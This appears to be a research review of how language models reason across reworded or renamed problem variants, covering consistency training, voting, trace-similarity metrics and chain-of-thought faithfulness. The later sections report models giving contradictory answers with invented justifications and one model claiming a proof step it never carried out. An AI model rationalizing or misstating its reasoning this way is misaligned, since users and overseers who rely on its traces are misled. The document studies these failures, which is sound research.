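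Suppose, for example, that a model is given four versions of the pen problem and four of a problem that asks how many five-seat vans 23 pupils need, with numbers that never divide evenly. Before training, it writes a different program each time and gets two versions of each problem right. After training, it always writes A × B − C for the pens, which is correct. For the vans, it always divides pupils by seats and drops the remainder, so its answer is always one van short. It still gets four of the eight answers right, but it now follows one procedure per problem. Zhou and colleagues found that rounding mistakes did remain after training.

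Their counts only partly support the conclusion. For Llama, the number of families with every version wrong rose from 20 to 48 out of 1,121, but the number with every version right rose far more. Before training, the model solved about 937 originals but missed at least one variant in 431 of those families, leaving 506 families (45%) entirely correct. After concrete training, it solved 989 originals and missed at least one variant in 213 of those families, leaving 776 (69%). For Mistral, the share of entirely correct families rose from 21% to 37%. These figures use Zhou and colleagues' automatic rounding of answers, but Llama's share rises as much without it.

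Family consistency improved greatly on GSM8K because the remaining errors were concentrated in fewer families. The average gap does not measure this concentration, and it would stay above zero even for a perfect solver because some of ReasonAgain's labels are wrong.

The training barely helped when the same Llama model reasoned in ordinary prose. The number of families with a correct original and a wrong variant fell only from 611 to 586. Accuracy on the original MATH problems fell slightly. Masking the numbers made almost no difference, although it should have helped if the problem was reliance on particular values. The training seems to have made the models better at writing programs for school problems, but not in a way that carried over to other kinds of reasoning.

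### Rewarding the abstract solution

*AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) had more success closing the gap. In this method, a larger model first replaces the numbers with symbols, so that Mara has in0 boxes with in1 pens in each and gives away in2. The trained model writes out0 = in0 × in1 and out1 = out0 − in2, and an equation solver puts the numbers back. It was trained first on worked examples, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts. The reward was higher when the formulas gave the right answer and when fewer symbols separated them from the reference solution.

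The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM-Symbolic.

| Method | Original problems | New names and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt | 95.0 | 87.7 |
| Worked examples only | 82.0 | 78.5 |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 91.0 | 90.2 |

The gap between scores on the originals and the variants shrank from 7.3 points to 0.8, but four points of that came from a lower score on the originals and only 2.5 from a higher score on the variants. Gao and colleagues suggest that contamination had inflated the earlier score on the originals. There were only 100 originals, so the four-point drop represents four problems. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, improved more convincingly, from 34.0% to 44.6% on the variants.

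Much of this consistency is built into the method. Once symbols have replaced the numbers, changing three boxes to six does not change the trained model's input. Irrelevant clauses are a better test, because the symbols do not remove them. On a separate set of GSM8K variants, such clauses lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 15.5 points with the ordinary prompt and by 6.9 points after the training.

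A more direct approach, used in *Co-rewarding* (2025), is to reward a model when its answers to the original and reworded questions agree. However, both answers can be wrong in the same way. The method also needs sound rewordings. When a model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote them, many were faulty and the training worked less well.

### Voting across rewordings

Other methods leave the model unchanged and use more computation on each answer. The simplest is to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. A user can also ask several rewordings of the question, so that an error specific to one wording is less likely to be the most common answer.

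Shi and colleagues go further and use rewordings to find the point where a trace might have gone wrong. The model solves the original problem and writes four rewordings of it. The program then places each rewording in front of the finished trace and checks, token by token, whether the model would now have written something else. It selects the token with the largest gap in probability between the model's new first choice and what it actually wrote. From there the model tries ten different continuations, each under the original question and all four rewordings. Continuation k receives the score

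c(k) = number of rewordings whose answer matches the answer to the original,

and the highest score decides the final answer, with a weighting by similarity to break ties. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 77.4 | 31.0 |
| Vote over 48 attempts at the original | 80.6 | 37.8 |
| Vote over 40 attempts at four rewordings | 83.6 | 40.6 |
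| New continuations, vote on the original wording | 87.2 | 48.2 |
| New continuations, agreement across rewordings | 88.2 | 50.0 |

Spreading the votes across reworded versions of a problem scored about three points higher than taking them all from the original wording. In the full method, checking agreement across rewordings added only one or two points to an ordinary vote, so most of the improvement came from choosing a good place to restart. The starting scores may also be low. Zhou and colleagues measured 91.9% for the same model with a step-by-step prompt on a subset of GSM8K, which is higher than the full method's score here, though their subset may be easier.

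Agreement is evidence of correctness but far from proof. In Shi and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, more than 90% of the correct continuations matched the answer to at least one of five rewordings, but so did about 30% of the incorrect ones. The rewordings can also be wrong, changing the problem. In one example from their published prompt, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, for a total of three. Two of the five sample rewordings change the white to one and a half times as much, for a total of five, and another changes it to "slightly less than double". A model that solved all of these correctly would appear inconsistent. The method also took six to eight times as long as a single attempt on GSM8K.

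### Rewriting the problem first

A system could choose the version of a problem that the model is most likely to solve, instead of comparing answers to several versions. Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of rewrite. Decomposition lists the subgoals, typed reformulation turns the task into another type, such as a planning or checking problem, and concept reduction removes the story. Averaged over eight models, accuracy was 56.0% on the original statements and 83.6% when a problem counted as solved if the model solved the original or any rewrite.

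That 27.6-point gain depends on knowing the right answer when choosing the version. It also includes the benefit of extra attempts. However, in the GPT-4o-mini controls described earlier, structured rewrites (76.0%) helped far more than six tries at the original (54.8%) or free paraphrases (60.3%).

To see how much of the gain is usable, Zhang and colleagues worked out which kind of rewrite suited which kind of problem and gave these preferences to GPT-4o. GPT-4o then chose whether and how to rewrite each of 1,064 new problems, without access to the answers. They compared these choices with those it made without the preferences and with random ones.

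| How the rewrite was chosen | Accuracy on all new problems | Change on the rewritten problems, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 61.7% | – |
| GPT-4o, unaided | 60.0% | −5.6 |
| At random | 61.4% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o with the learned preferences | 63.8% | +11.0 |

The rule raised accuracy by only about two points overall because it rewrote fewer than one problem in five. Much of the gain came from two models, Llama-3.1-8B (5.9 points) and Llama-3.1-70B (3.2 points). The other six gained 1.2 points on average. For GPT-4o-mini, random choices did slightly better than the rule (61.2% against 60.2%).

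Unaided rewriting did harm because the kind of rewrite that helps with one problem can make a model fail another. In one published case, a question asked how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work. GPT-4o-mini answered the original correctly but gave a wrong answer when the question was rewritten as a policy evaluation with extra detail. After unaided rewriting, models failed 13.0% of the problems they had solved in their original form, compared with 1.3% under the learned rule.

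Many of the rewrites are not strictly isomorphic to the original because they may add subgoals. A rewrite of the pen problem could say, "First find how many pens Mara has in all. Then find how many remain after she gives five away." The answer is still seven, but the text includes the plan that the solver was supposed to find. If a model solves this version and misses the original, it can carry out the steps but may have trouble choosing them.

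## Comparing the written reasoning across variants

Most of the scores so far compare only final answers, and even measures with "reasoning" in their names often do this. In *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), "reasoning consistency" is the share of a model's solutions that end in its most common answer. *LGMT* (2026) rewrites logic problems in 20 ways but compares only the model's verdicts on whether a conclusion follows. A model could use different reasoning to reach seven for the pens and for the lemons, and anyone who reads the traces to check the answers would have two arguments to check.

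### What procedural consistency would mean

Let q be the base problem and f the mapping that turns pens into lemons. A model is *procedurally consistent* if its traces for the lemons, once the names are translated back, have the same distribution of steps as its traces for the pens. For every sequence of steps r,

P(r | q) = P(f(r) | f(q)).

The definition uses probabilities because a problem can have several valid solutions. Simon and Hayes define isomorphic problems by mapping the successive situations in one problem onto those in the other. *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (2026) notes that this definition does not fully fit physics problems, because people may solve the same problem in different ways.

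The pen problem can be solved in at least two ways. In the *total route*, the solver multiplies 3 × 4 to get 12 pens, then subtracts five to get seven. In the *box route*, the solver treats the five pens as one full box and one loose pen. Taking away the full box leaves two boxes, or eight pens, and taking away the loose pen leaves seven.

Suppose a model takes the total route on 70% of its attempts and the box route on the rest, for both the pens and the lemons. The model is consistent, but one trace from each version would show different routes 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), as often as two traces for the pens would. A single match is also weak evidence of consistency. If a model always took the total route for the pens but only 60% of the time for the lemons, 60% of comparisons would still show the same route.

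Researchers therefore need to rerun both versions. Let a be the share of attempts that take the total route on the base problem, and b the share on the variant. The excess divergence is

(rate of different routes between versions) − (average rate between reruns of the same version) = (a − b)².

If a is 50% and b is 90%, traces from different versions differ half the time. Two traces for the base problem also differ half the time, so comparing against base reruns alone would miss the change. Two traces for the variant differ 18% of the time. The average of the two rerun rates is 34%, and the rate between versions is 16 points higher.

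On hard problems, reruns can differ a great deal. In *SliceGraph*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) collected traces from three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, 64 for each of 318 mathematics and science problems. They cut the traces into segments of 256 tokens, recorded which neurons were most active in each segment, and grouped traces that passed through similar states into families. In 85.5% of the 954 combinations of model and problem, correct traces with the same answer fell into more than one family. Among combinations with at least two such traces, an average of 76.6% of the pairs of these traces came from different families.

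These families are narrower than what a person would call a strategy. Two annotators compared 77 pairs of traces from eight problems. Where they reached a clear verdict, they saw the same strategy in 94.4% of pairs from the same family, but a different strategy in only 47.6% of pairs from different families. If those rates held for all the problems, nearly two in five pairs of correct traces for the identical problem would use different strategies. That estimate is rough because it is based on only eight problems, but it shows that one pair of traces reveals little about whether a model reasons consistently across variants.

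### Text, steps and calculations

Whether two traces count as different also depends on how researchers compare them. Here are three correct traces for the pen problem.

| Trace | Text |
|---|---|
| A | Mara has 3 × 4 = 12 pens. She gives away 5 pens, so she has 12 − 5 = 7 pens left. |
| B | Multiply boxes by contents: 3 × 4 = 12. Subtract the donation: 12 − 5 = 7. |
| C | Mara gives away 1 full box and 5 − 4 = 1 loose pen. She has 3 − 1 = 2 boxes left, so 2 × 4 = 8 pens. Taking off the loose pen, she has 8 − 1 = 7 pens. |

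A and C together contain 17 different words, not counting numbers, and share eight of them. A and B share none. A therefore looks closer to C than to B by word overlap, although A and B do the same calculations and C takes the box route.

Most studies use embeddings instead of counting words. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

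cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

An embedding can capture that "donation" and "gives away" are related. But all three traces are about the same pens and reach the same answer, so comparing whole texts would probably give every pair a fairly high score.

Whole-text similarity scores can stay high even when the answers differ. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) ran seven models three times on each of 975 questions and compared the traces with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings. Average similarity between reruns ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 across the models, while only 49% to 78% of the answers matched.

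For Llama 3.1 70B on yes/no questions, trace similarity was 0.86, but answer agreement was only 29%. At least two of any three yes/no answers must match, so agreement cannot fall below a third unless some replies have no readable answer. Some of the apparent disagreement must therefore come from missing answers, perhaps because most models were limited to 256 tokens.

A graph of the calculations ignores the wording. Each calculation is a node, and an arrow leads from it to any later calculation that uses its result:

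- A and B: (3 × 4 = 12) → (12 − 5 = 7)
- C: (3 − 1 = 2) → (2 × 4 = 8) → (8 − 1 = 7), with another arrow from (5 − 4 = 1) to (8 − 1 = 7)

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes two ways to compare such graphs. The stricter one requires the same calculations and intermediate values, in the same order of dependence. It suits problems with new names or reordered facts. The looser one compares only the operations and their connections, so it also works when the numbers change. On the version with six boxes of seven pens, 6 × 7 = 42 and 42 − 8 = 34 matches A under the looser comparison. But 7 × 8 = 56 and 56 − 6 = 50 also matches, because this comparison doesn't check whether the numbers are in the right places.

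Graphs can also exaggerate small differences. Both methods would treat A and a trace that writes 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 as different, although most readers would see the same plan in both. Both methods also need traces that contain arithmetic. For contest mathematics, Wang and Reid used a language model to judge whether two traces followed the same plan. In a check on 5,562 GSM8K items, its judgments agreed only moderately with another model's (kappa 0.59).

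Wang and Reid paired short and long traces in which a model followed the same plan for the same question, rather than for variants of it. For most of the reasoning models, the longer trace was no more or less likely to be correct. So if a model writes more about the lemons but follows the same plan, the extra length alone is little reason to expect an error.

### The same question in seven languages

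In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning traces for questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. An accurate translation keeps every fact and quantity, so it is close to a strictly isomorphic reformulation, although a model may know one language better than another.

Six models each answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU-ProX (academic multiple choice), StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need common sense) and SciBench (university science problems). The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B, and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models ran at temperature 0 and had to number their steps. Sun and colleagues compared two reasoning traces only when both reached the correct answer, and they dropped a question if a language model judged any of its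 correctly answered traces invalid.

They calculated three scores for each pair of traces:

- *Whole-response similarity*, H, is the cosine between embeddings of the two complete traces.
- *Step content*, S, compares smaller pieces. A program finds the best match for each step anywhere in the other trace. If P is the average quality of these matches for the first trace's steps and R the average for the second's, then S = 2PR / (P + R).
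- *Step order*, τ, applies Kendall's tau, the measure used earlier for premises, to the order of the matched steps. If two steps match the same step in the other trace, they add nothing but still count in the total.

Some languages have higher embedding similarities than others, so Sun and colleagues rescaled the sentence similarities that S and τ are based on. On the new scale, 0 is the average similarity of sentences from different questions, and 1, the maximum, is close to the highest similarity between a sentence and its translation.

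Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, averages ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 for H, 0.50 to 0.63 for S, and 0.31 to 0.47 for τ. Sun and colleagues conclude that correct answers can hide large differences in the reasoning that users see.

The three ranges are not directly comparable, because the scores use different scales and H comes from a different embedding model. Sun and colleagues tested the scores on a five-step English trace about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop, comparing it with altered Chinese versions:

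| Chinese version | H | S | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Same steps, reversed | 0.83 | 0.86 | −0.96 |
| Unrelated trace | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Reversing the steps changed τ and almost nothing else, as it should. A direct translation reached only 0.83 on S, so a score of 0.6 is closer to agreement than it looks. The unrelated trace scored higher on τ than any average in the main experiment, so a τ of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how well the steps match. τ also depends on how heavily the calculation weights the best matches. Other reasonable settings moved its average up or down by 0.1 to 0.2 or more.

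Comparing ranks avoids the problem of different scales. Of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-response similarity, 52% to 67% were outside the top quarter for step content, compared with the 75% expected if the two scores were unrelated. Whole-response similarity therefore predicts similarity in step content, but only weakly.

One StrategyQA question is whether it is safe to wear sandals in snow. The answer was no in both the English and Spanish traces, with an H of 0.88 but an S of only 0.34. The supporting points differed, with the English trace covering whether thick socks would help and the Spanish one comparing sandals with winter boots.

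S can also be low when the reasoning is the same. In a SciBench problem, a gas is compressed by 2.20 dm³ to a final volume of 4.65 dm³ and a final pressure of 5.04 bar, and the solver must find the original pressure. The published Hindi and Russian traces both add the volumes to get 6.85 dm³, calculate 5.04 × 4.65 / 6.85 ≈ 3.42 bar, and convert this to 3.38 atmospheres. Their calculation graphs are identical apart from rounding, yet S is 0.27. One trace lists the given data as a separate step, and the other gives Boyle's law its own step. The score seems to depend heavily on how a trace divides and words its steps.

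### Two English wordings

The control that kept the language the same is the closest comparison to ordinary variants. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased about 100 questions from each benchmark, reusing as little of the original wording as possible. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered both versions, and 337 comparisons passed the checks on answers and traces. The table gives the range of average scores across the six model-benchmark combinations.

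| Traces compared | H | S | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two English wordings | 0.90–0.93 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.34–0.60 |
| English and another language | 0.79–0.81 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.27–0.50 |

S was higher between the two English traces for 272 of the 337 questions, by an average of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.077 to 0.103). The rescaling may favour the English pairs, but by no more than 0.024, so it cannot explain the difference.

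Sun and colleagues emphasise that changing the language increases divergence, but how much divergence remains within one language matters more for the question of consistency across variants. Averaged over all 337 comparisons, S was about 0.63 between two English wordings and 0.54 between languages. The shortfall from a perfect score of 1 was therefore about four fifths as large within English as between languages. Measured from the 0.83 that a direct translation achieved, it was still about two thirds as large.

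This does not show that rewording changed the models' procedures. The control has one paraphrase per question and no reruns, and running at temperature 0 can make a tiny change look large. Suppose a model's first word determines its route, and the probability of the total route is 51% for the pens and 49% for the lemons. At temperature 0, the model would always take the total route for the pens and the box route for the lemons, even though the probabilities are nearly the same.

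Rewording a problem may change the written reasoning little more than repeated sampling does. In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), traces from rephrased prompts were generally only modestly less similar than traces from repeated sampling, and in three of nine combinations of model and dataset they were more similar. However, these scores use embeddings of whole traces, which can miss a change in how the model solves the problem.

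### What readers noticed

Sun and colleagues tested whether their scores reflect differences that people notice by asking bilingual volunteers to compare traces from Claude Opus 4.6. The volunteers rated 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs as the same, partially different or substantially different, without seeing any scores. The table gives the rank correlation between the volunteers' ratings and each score.

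| Score | English–Chinese | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Step content, S | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Step order, τ | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Whole-response similarity, H | −0.07 | 0.03 |

The advantage of S over H was significant in both language pairs (p = 0.007), but correlations near 0.4 leave most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation is noise in the ratings, since the annotators agreed only moderately with one another. When traces differed, annotators mainly pointed to missing content, steps divided differently and changes in order, and less often to wording alone.

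Both groups of annotators also rated the same 12 pairs of English traces. On a scale from 0 (substantially different) to 2 (the same), the two groups' ratings averaged 1.36 and 1.31 for these pairs, and 1.29 and 1.28 for the bilingual pairs. Twelve pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and Sun and colleagues chose the bilingual pairs to cover a wide range of scores. Still, there is no sign in the ratings that annotators saw much more difference between languages than within English.

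Traces also diverged more on harder questions. For English paired with Chinese or Spanish, average S among correct pairs was 0.53 when only two of the seven languages led to a correct answer and 0.58 when all seven did. Difficulty could therefore make traces diverge even if the model treated both versions alike. A study of variants that compares only correct traces would also leave out the problems where restatement hurt performance most.

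### Renamed and reordered problems

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, by de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, uses metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering. When testers do not know a program's correct output, they can change the input in a way that should affect the output predictably, then check whether it does. Here the input is a science or mathematics problem. Paraphrasing the problem, reordering its facts, lengthening or shortening it, or placing it in an academic or business setting should not change the solution. The eight versions of each problem also include the unchanged text and a "contrastive" version with potentially misleading comparisons.

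The published average similarities, apparently between traces for different versions, range from 0.53 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.91 for Qwen3-30B. A second measure, stability, compares the embedding of each solution with that of a reference solution and counts a change of less than 0.05 as stable. Qwen3-30B again scored highest, at 79.6%. A stable solution isn't necessarily correct, since one that ends in eight pens could have nearly the same embedding as one that ends in seven.

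Trace length may have affected both measures. Replies could run to 1,024 tokens, but the embedding model processes only the first 256 by default, so it may have missed the later steps of long solutions. The 1,024-token limit could also have cut off replies from models that write long traces, such as DeepSeek-R1.

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust. The Qwen3 models fit this pattern, but the GPT-OSS models do not. The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model had a stability of 64.5%, compared with 27.0% for the 20-billion-parameter one, and its traces were more alike. Hermes 405B also had higher stability and trace similarity than Hermes 70B, though its scores changed by a larger amount on average.

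Few studies compare models' written reasoning step by step after renaming or reordering alone. Han and colleagues renamed the characters in word problems, but their flip rate depends only on the final answers. Hao and colleagues gave problems new settings and used a program to check that the reference solutions followed the original plans step by step, but they didn't apply this check to the tested models' solutions. Abdaljalil and colleagues paired science problems that were meant to share a solution procedure, but judged the models by whether their answers were correct.

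In one test from *DEVAL* (2025), a model lists the numbers of the premises it used, then does so again with the premises in reverse order. With five premises, a model that cited the first and fourth should now cite the fifth and second. The test can show that a model relied on different premises even when its conclusion stayed the same, but not that it combined them differently.

Variants of GSM8K problems that change only the names would allow a fuller test. Researchers could run each version many times, substitute the original names back into the written reasoning, and compare the calculation graphs. Because the numbers stay the same, they could use the stricter comparison and measure whether the graphs differ more between versions than between reruns of the same version.

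## What differing traces say about trusting them

Suppose a model answers seven for both the pens and the lemons, but takes the total route in one trace and the box route in the other. Whether this is a reason to distrust the traces depends on what a reader wants from them. There are three things to ask about any trace:

- Is it a valid derivation, in which every step follows from the problem or from earlier steps?
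- Did it influence the answer, so that a different trace could have led to a different answer?
- Does it predict what the model will do on an equivalent problem?

A trace can pass some of these tests and fail others. A model might write, "3 + 4 = 7, so Mara has seven pens left." The answer is right, but the derivation is invalid because it adds boxes to pens and ignores the pens she gave away. If the model did work this way, though, the trace influenced the answer, and a reader could use it to predict correctly that the model will answer 13 instead of 34 for six boxes of seven pens. Another model might recall the answer from its training data and then write out the correct calculation. Its trace is valid, but it had no influence on the answer and is a poor guide to how the model will handle new numbers.

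A reader can check validity by comparing the trace with the problem, but testing influence takes an experiment. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish three properties. A trace is sufficient if it contains enough information to determine the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer for someone who already has the trace:

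I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.

Here P is the prompt, C is the trace, A is the answer, and I measures how much information P gives about A once C is known. Even a trace with all three properties can leave out something important. If a user suggests an answer and the model picks a calculation that reaches it, the calculation may fully determine the answer even though the trace doesn't show why the model picked it.

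### Four combinations of answers and traces

For two strictly isomorphic problems, the answers can match or differ, and so can the traces after a reader translates the names back.

If a model gives matching answers and matching traces for two versions of a problem, the match is evidence of consistency but only weak evidence that either trace reflects what determined the answer. A stable procedure would produce this match, but a model could also produce it by recalling the answer "seven" both times and adding the same textbook calculation as a rationalization.

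If the answers match but the traces differ, both traces may still be faithful. The model may use the total route for the pens and the box route for the lemons. Or it may have settled on seven before writing the steps. To find out which, an experimenter could change the 12 to 11 in the total route and the 8 to 9 in the box route, then let the model finish. If it answers six and eight, it was using those steps.

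When both the answers and the traces differ, at least one answer is wrong, and comparing the traces can help locate the error. A model that writes 3 × 4 = 11 for the lemons and answers six has made a mistake, but its trace may still faithfully show how it reached that answer. The traces are more suspect if the differences between them keep favouring the same answer.

When a model gives different answers after matching traces, the traces cannot explain the difference, which is a clear warning against trusting them. Either the model chose its final answer partly at random, or something in the prompt affected the answer without appearing in the trace. Generating the answer several times after each trace would help show which happened. Jia and colleagues give an example in which a misleading hint changes a model's answer while the trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

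### Contradictory answers with plausible reasons

The best case for distrusting traces comes from ordinary questions with no hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" One answer should be yes and the other no, so a model that answers no to both contradicts itself.

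Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the published trace, it reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published trace for that question, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

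The full test had 4,834 pairs of questions about places, people, books, films and other subjects, with ten answers to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points across all questions of that type. The correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean.

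| Model | Flagged pairs | 95% confidence interval, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 12.6% to 14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 6.7% to 8.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 5.9% to 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 1.8% to 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84% | 1.5% to 2.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | 0.25% | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% | 0.0% to 0.1% |
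| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 0.9% to 1.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 0.1% to 0.3% |

Reasoning models generally had lower rates. DeepSeek R1's was less than a third of V3's, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell sharply with extended reasoning. But GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did as well as R1, and some of Claude's improvement came from caution. With 1,024 reasoning tokens, Claude declined to give a clear yes or no at least once on 27% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the number of flagged pairs rose from two to about 12. Claude now invented reasons for its answers to some questions it had previously declined.

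A contradiction doesn't prove that the model made up its reasons to fit an answer. Reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, and the answer might then follow honestly from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues give two main reasons to suspect bias instead:

- In some flagged pairs, the model used the same facts both times but switched arguments, as in the published traces about the Ajay River. Faulty recall cannot explain these cases, which made up a median of 18% of flagged pairs across eight models.
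- In Llama 3.3 70B, the model's internal activity before it began reasoning predicted how often it would answer yes to a given type of question. The prediction explained about two thirds of the variation between types, including subjects that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. In a median of 52% of flagged pairs, the facts the model cited changed between versions but its style of argument did not. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that models cited the right fact in one version and the wrong one in the other, which looks like motivated selection. But they had flagged only pairs in which the model did much better on one question, so this pattern partly results from how they chose the pairs. The prediction from internal activity is the best result from many layers and positions in one model, and it does not show that the lean caused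 the answers.

Ambiguous questions are a bigger problem for the results on the strongest models. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filters and judged about 2% ambiguous. That is far more than the 0.37% flagged for DeepSeek R1 or the 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so ambiguity could account for all of those, but not for GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%. Allowing models to answer "N/A" roughly halved Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate, to 1.03%, but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's. In another test, on places with nearly the same latitude or longitude, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 9.06%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no flagged pairs.

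There is therefore strong evidence that the weaker models systematically contradict themselves, but little evidence that the stronger ones do. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

### Useful text that is not a valid derivation

Facts about rivers and films are hard to check step by step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) instead used synthetic school arithmetic problems, for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step needs. The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems requiring up to 15 operations and tested them on problems requiring up to 23.

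The researchers trained some models on valid traces. For others, they scrambled the beginning of each trace, replaced the trace with one from an unrelated problem, or left the trace out. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Traces in training | 15 or fewer operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
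| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The models trained on scrambled or swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. The swapped traces seem to have been useless, since models trained without any trace did slightly better. The 82% accuracy on familiar problems came mainly from short ones, which a model can solve without writing out any steps.

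Partly scrambled traces did help. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for the model without traces. Calling these traces "never valid" overstates how garbled they were, because a single scrambled block was enough to fail the check. Only the beginning was unreadable, and the rest was well formed. In the 10% condition, about four fifths of the text stayed in order.

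The model trained on valid traces is the more important case, because nothing in its training encouraged invalid ones. The share of its correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% with 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no errors in format or arithmetic, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to find the fault. For example, a step could use the wrong quantity when it and the right one both happened to equal 21.

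Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses. All the arithmetic was modulo 23, and a model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. If nearly every wrong answer also had an invalid trace, about 30% of the invalid traces on the hardest problems led to the right answer, so guessing could explain at most about half of those.

In traces from the original problems, the model almost never calculated a quantity it didn't need, which looks like planning. Puduppully and colleagues then kept each problem's text but asked about a different quantity. The share of correct answers whose traces included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems with 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on problems with more irrelevant facts. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question. Comparing the variants therefore showed that at least some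 of the apparent planning was a habit of calculating towards a particular part of the problem, which was not visible in individual traces.

These rates do not transfer directly to deployed models, which are thousands of times larger and trained far more broadly, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating. But part of the concern still applies, because developers often reward reasoning models for correct final answers without checking the steps. Such training does not directly encourage valid derivations.

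Deployed models have also reached correct answers through invalid steps. Arcuschin and colleagues tested six models on 215 Putnam problems. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers, and the answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of values for n = 2, then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every larger n, though its trace contained no such examination. In all three comparisons of a reasoning model with a standard model from the same developer, the reasoning model took such shortcuts in a smaller share of its correct answers.

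### Changing the trace and watching the answer

The simplest way to test whether a trace influences the answer is to cut the trace short. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter model answer multiple-choice questions when given none, some or all of its own trace. The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

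A trace that has little influence on the answer may still be accurate. The model answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly both with and without a trace, so a trace was hardly necessary. The model may solve an easy problem first and then accurately describe how it did so. A trace can also influence answers without improving accuracy much. On a set of logic questions, the trace changed answers more often than in any other task except algebra, but accuracy rose by only one point.

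Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into traces and let the model continue. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model was not using its trace. That inference is much weaker for reasoning models, which often correct mistakes in their traces.

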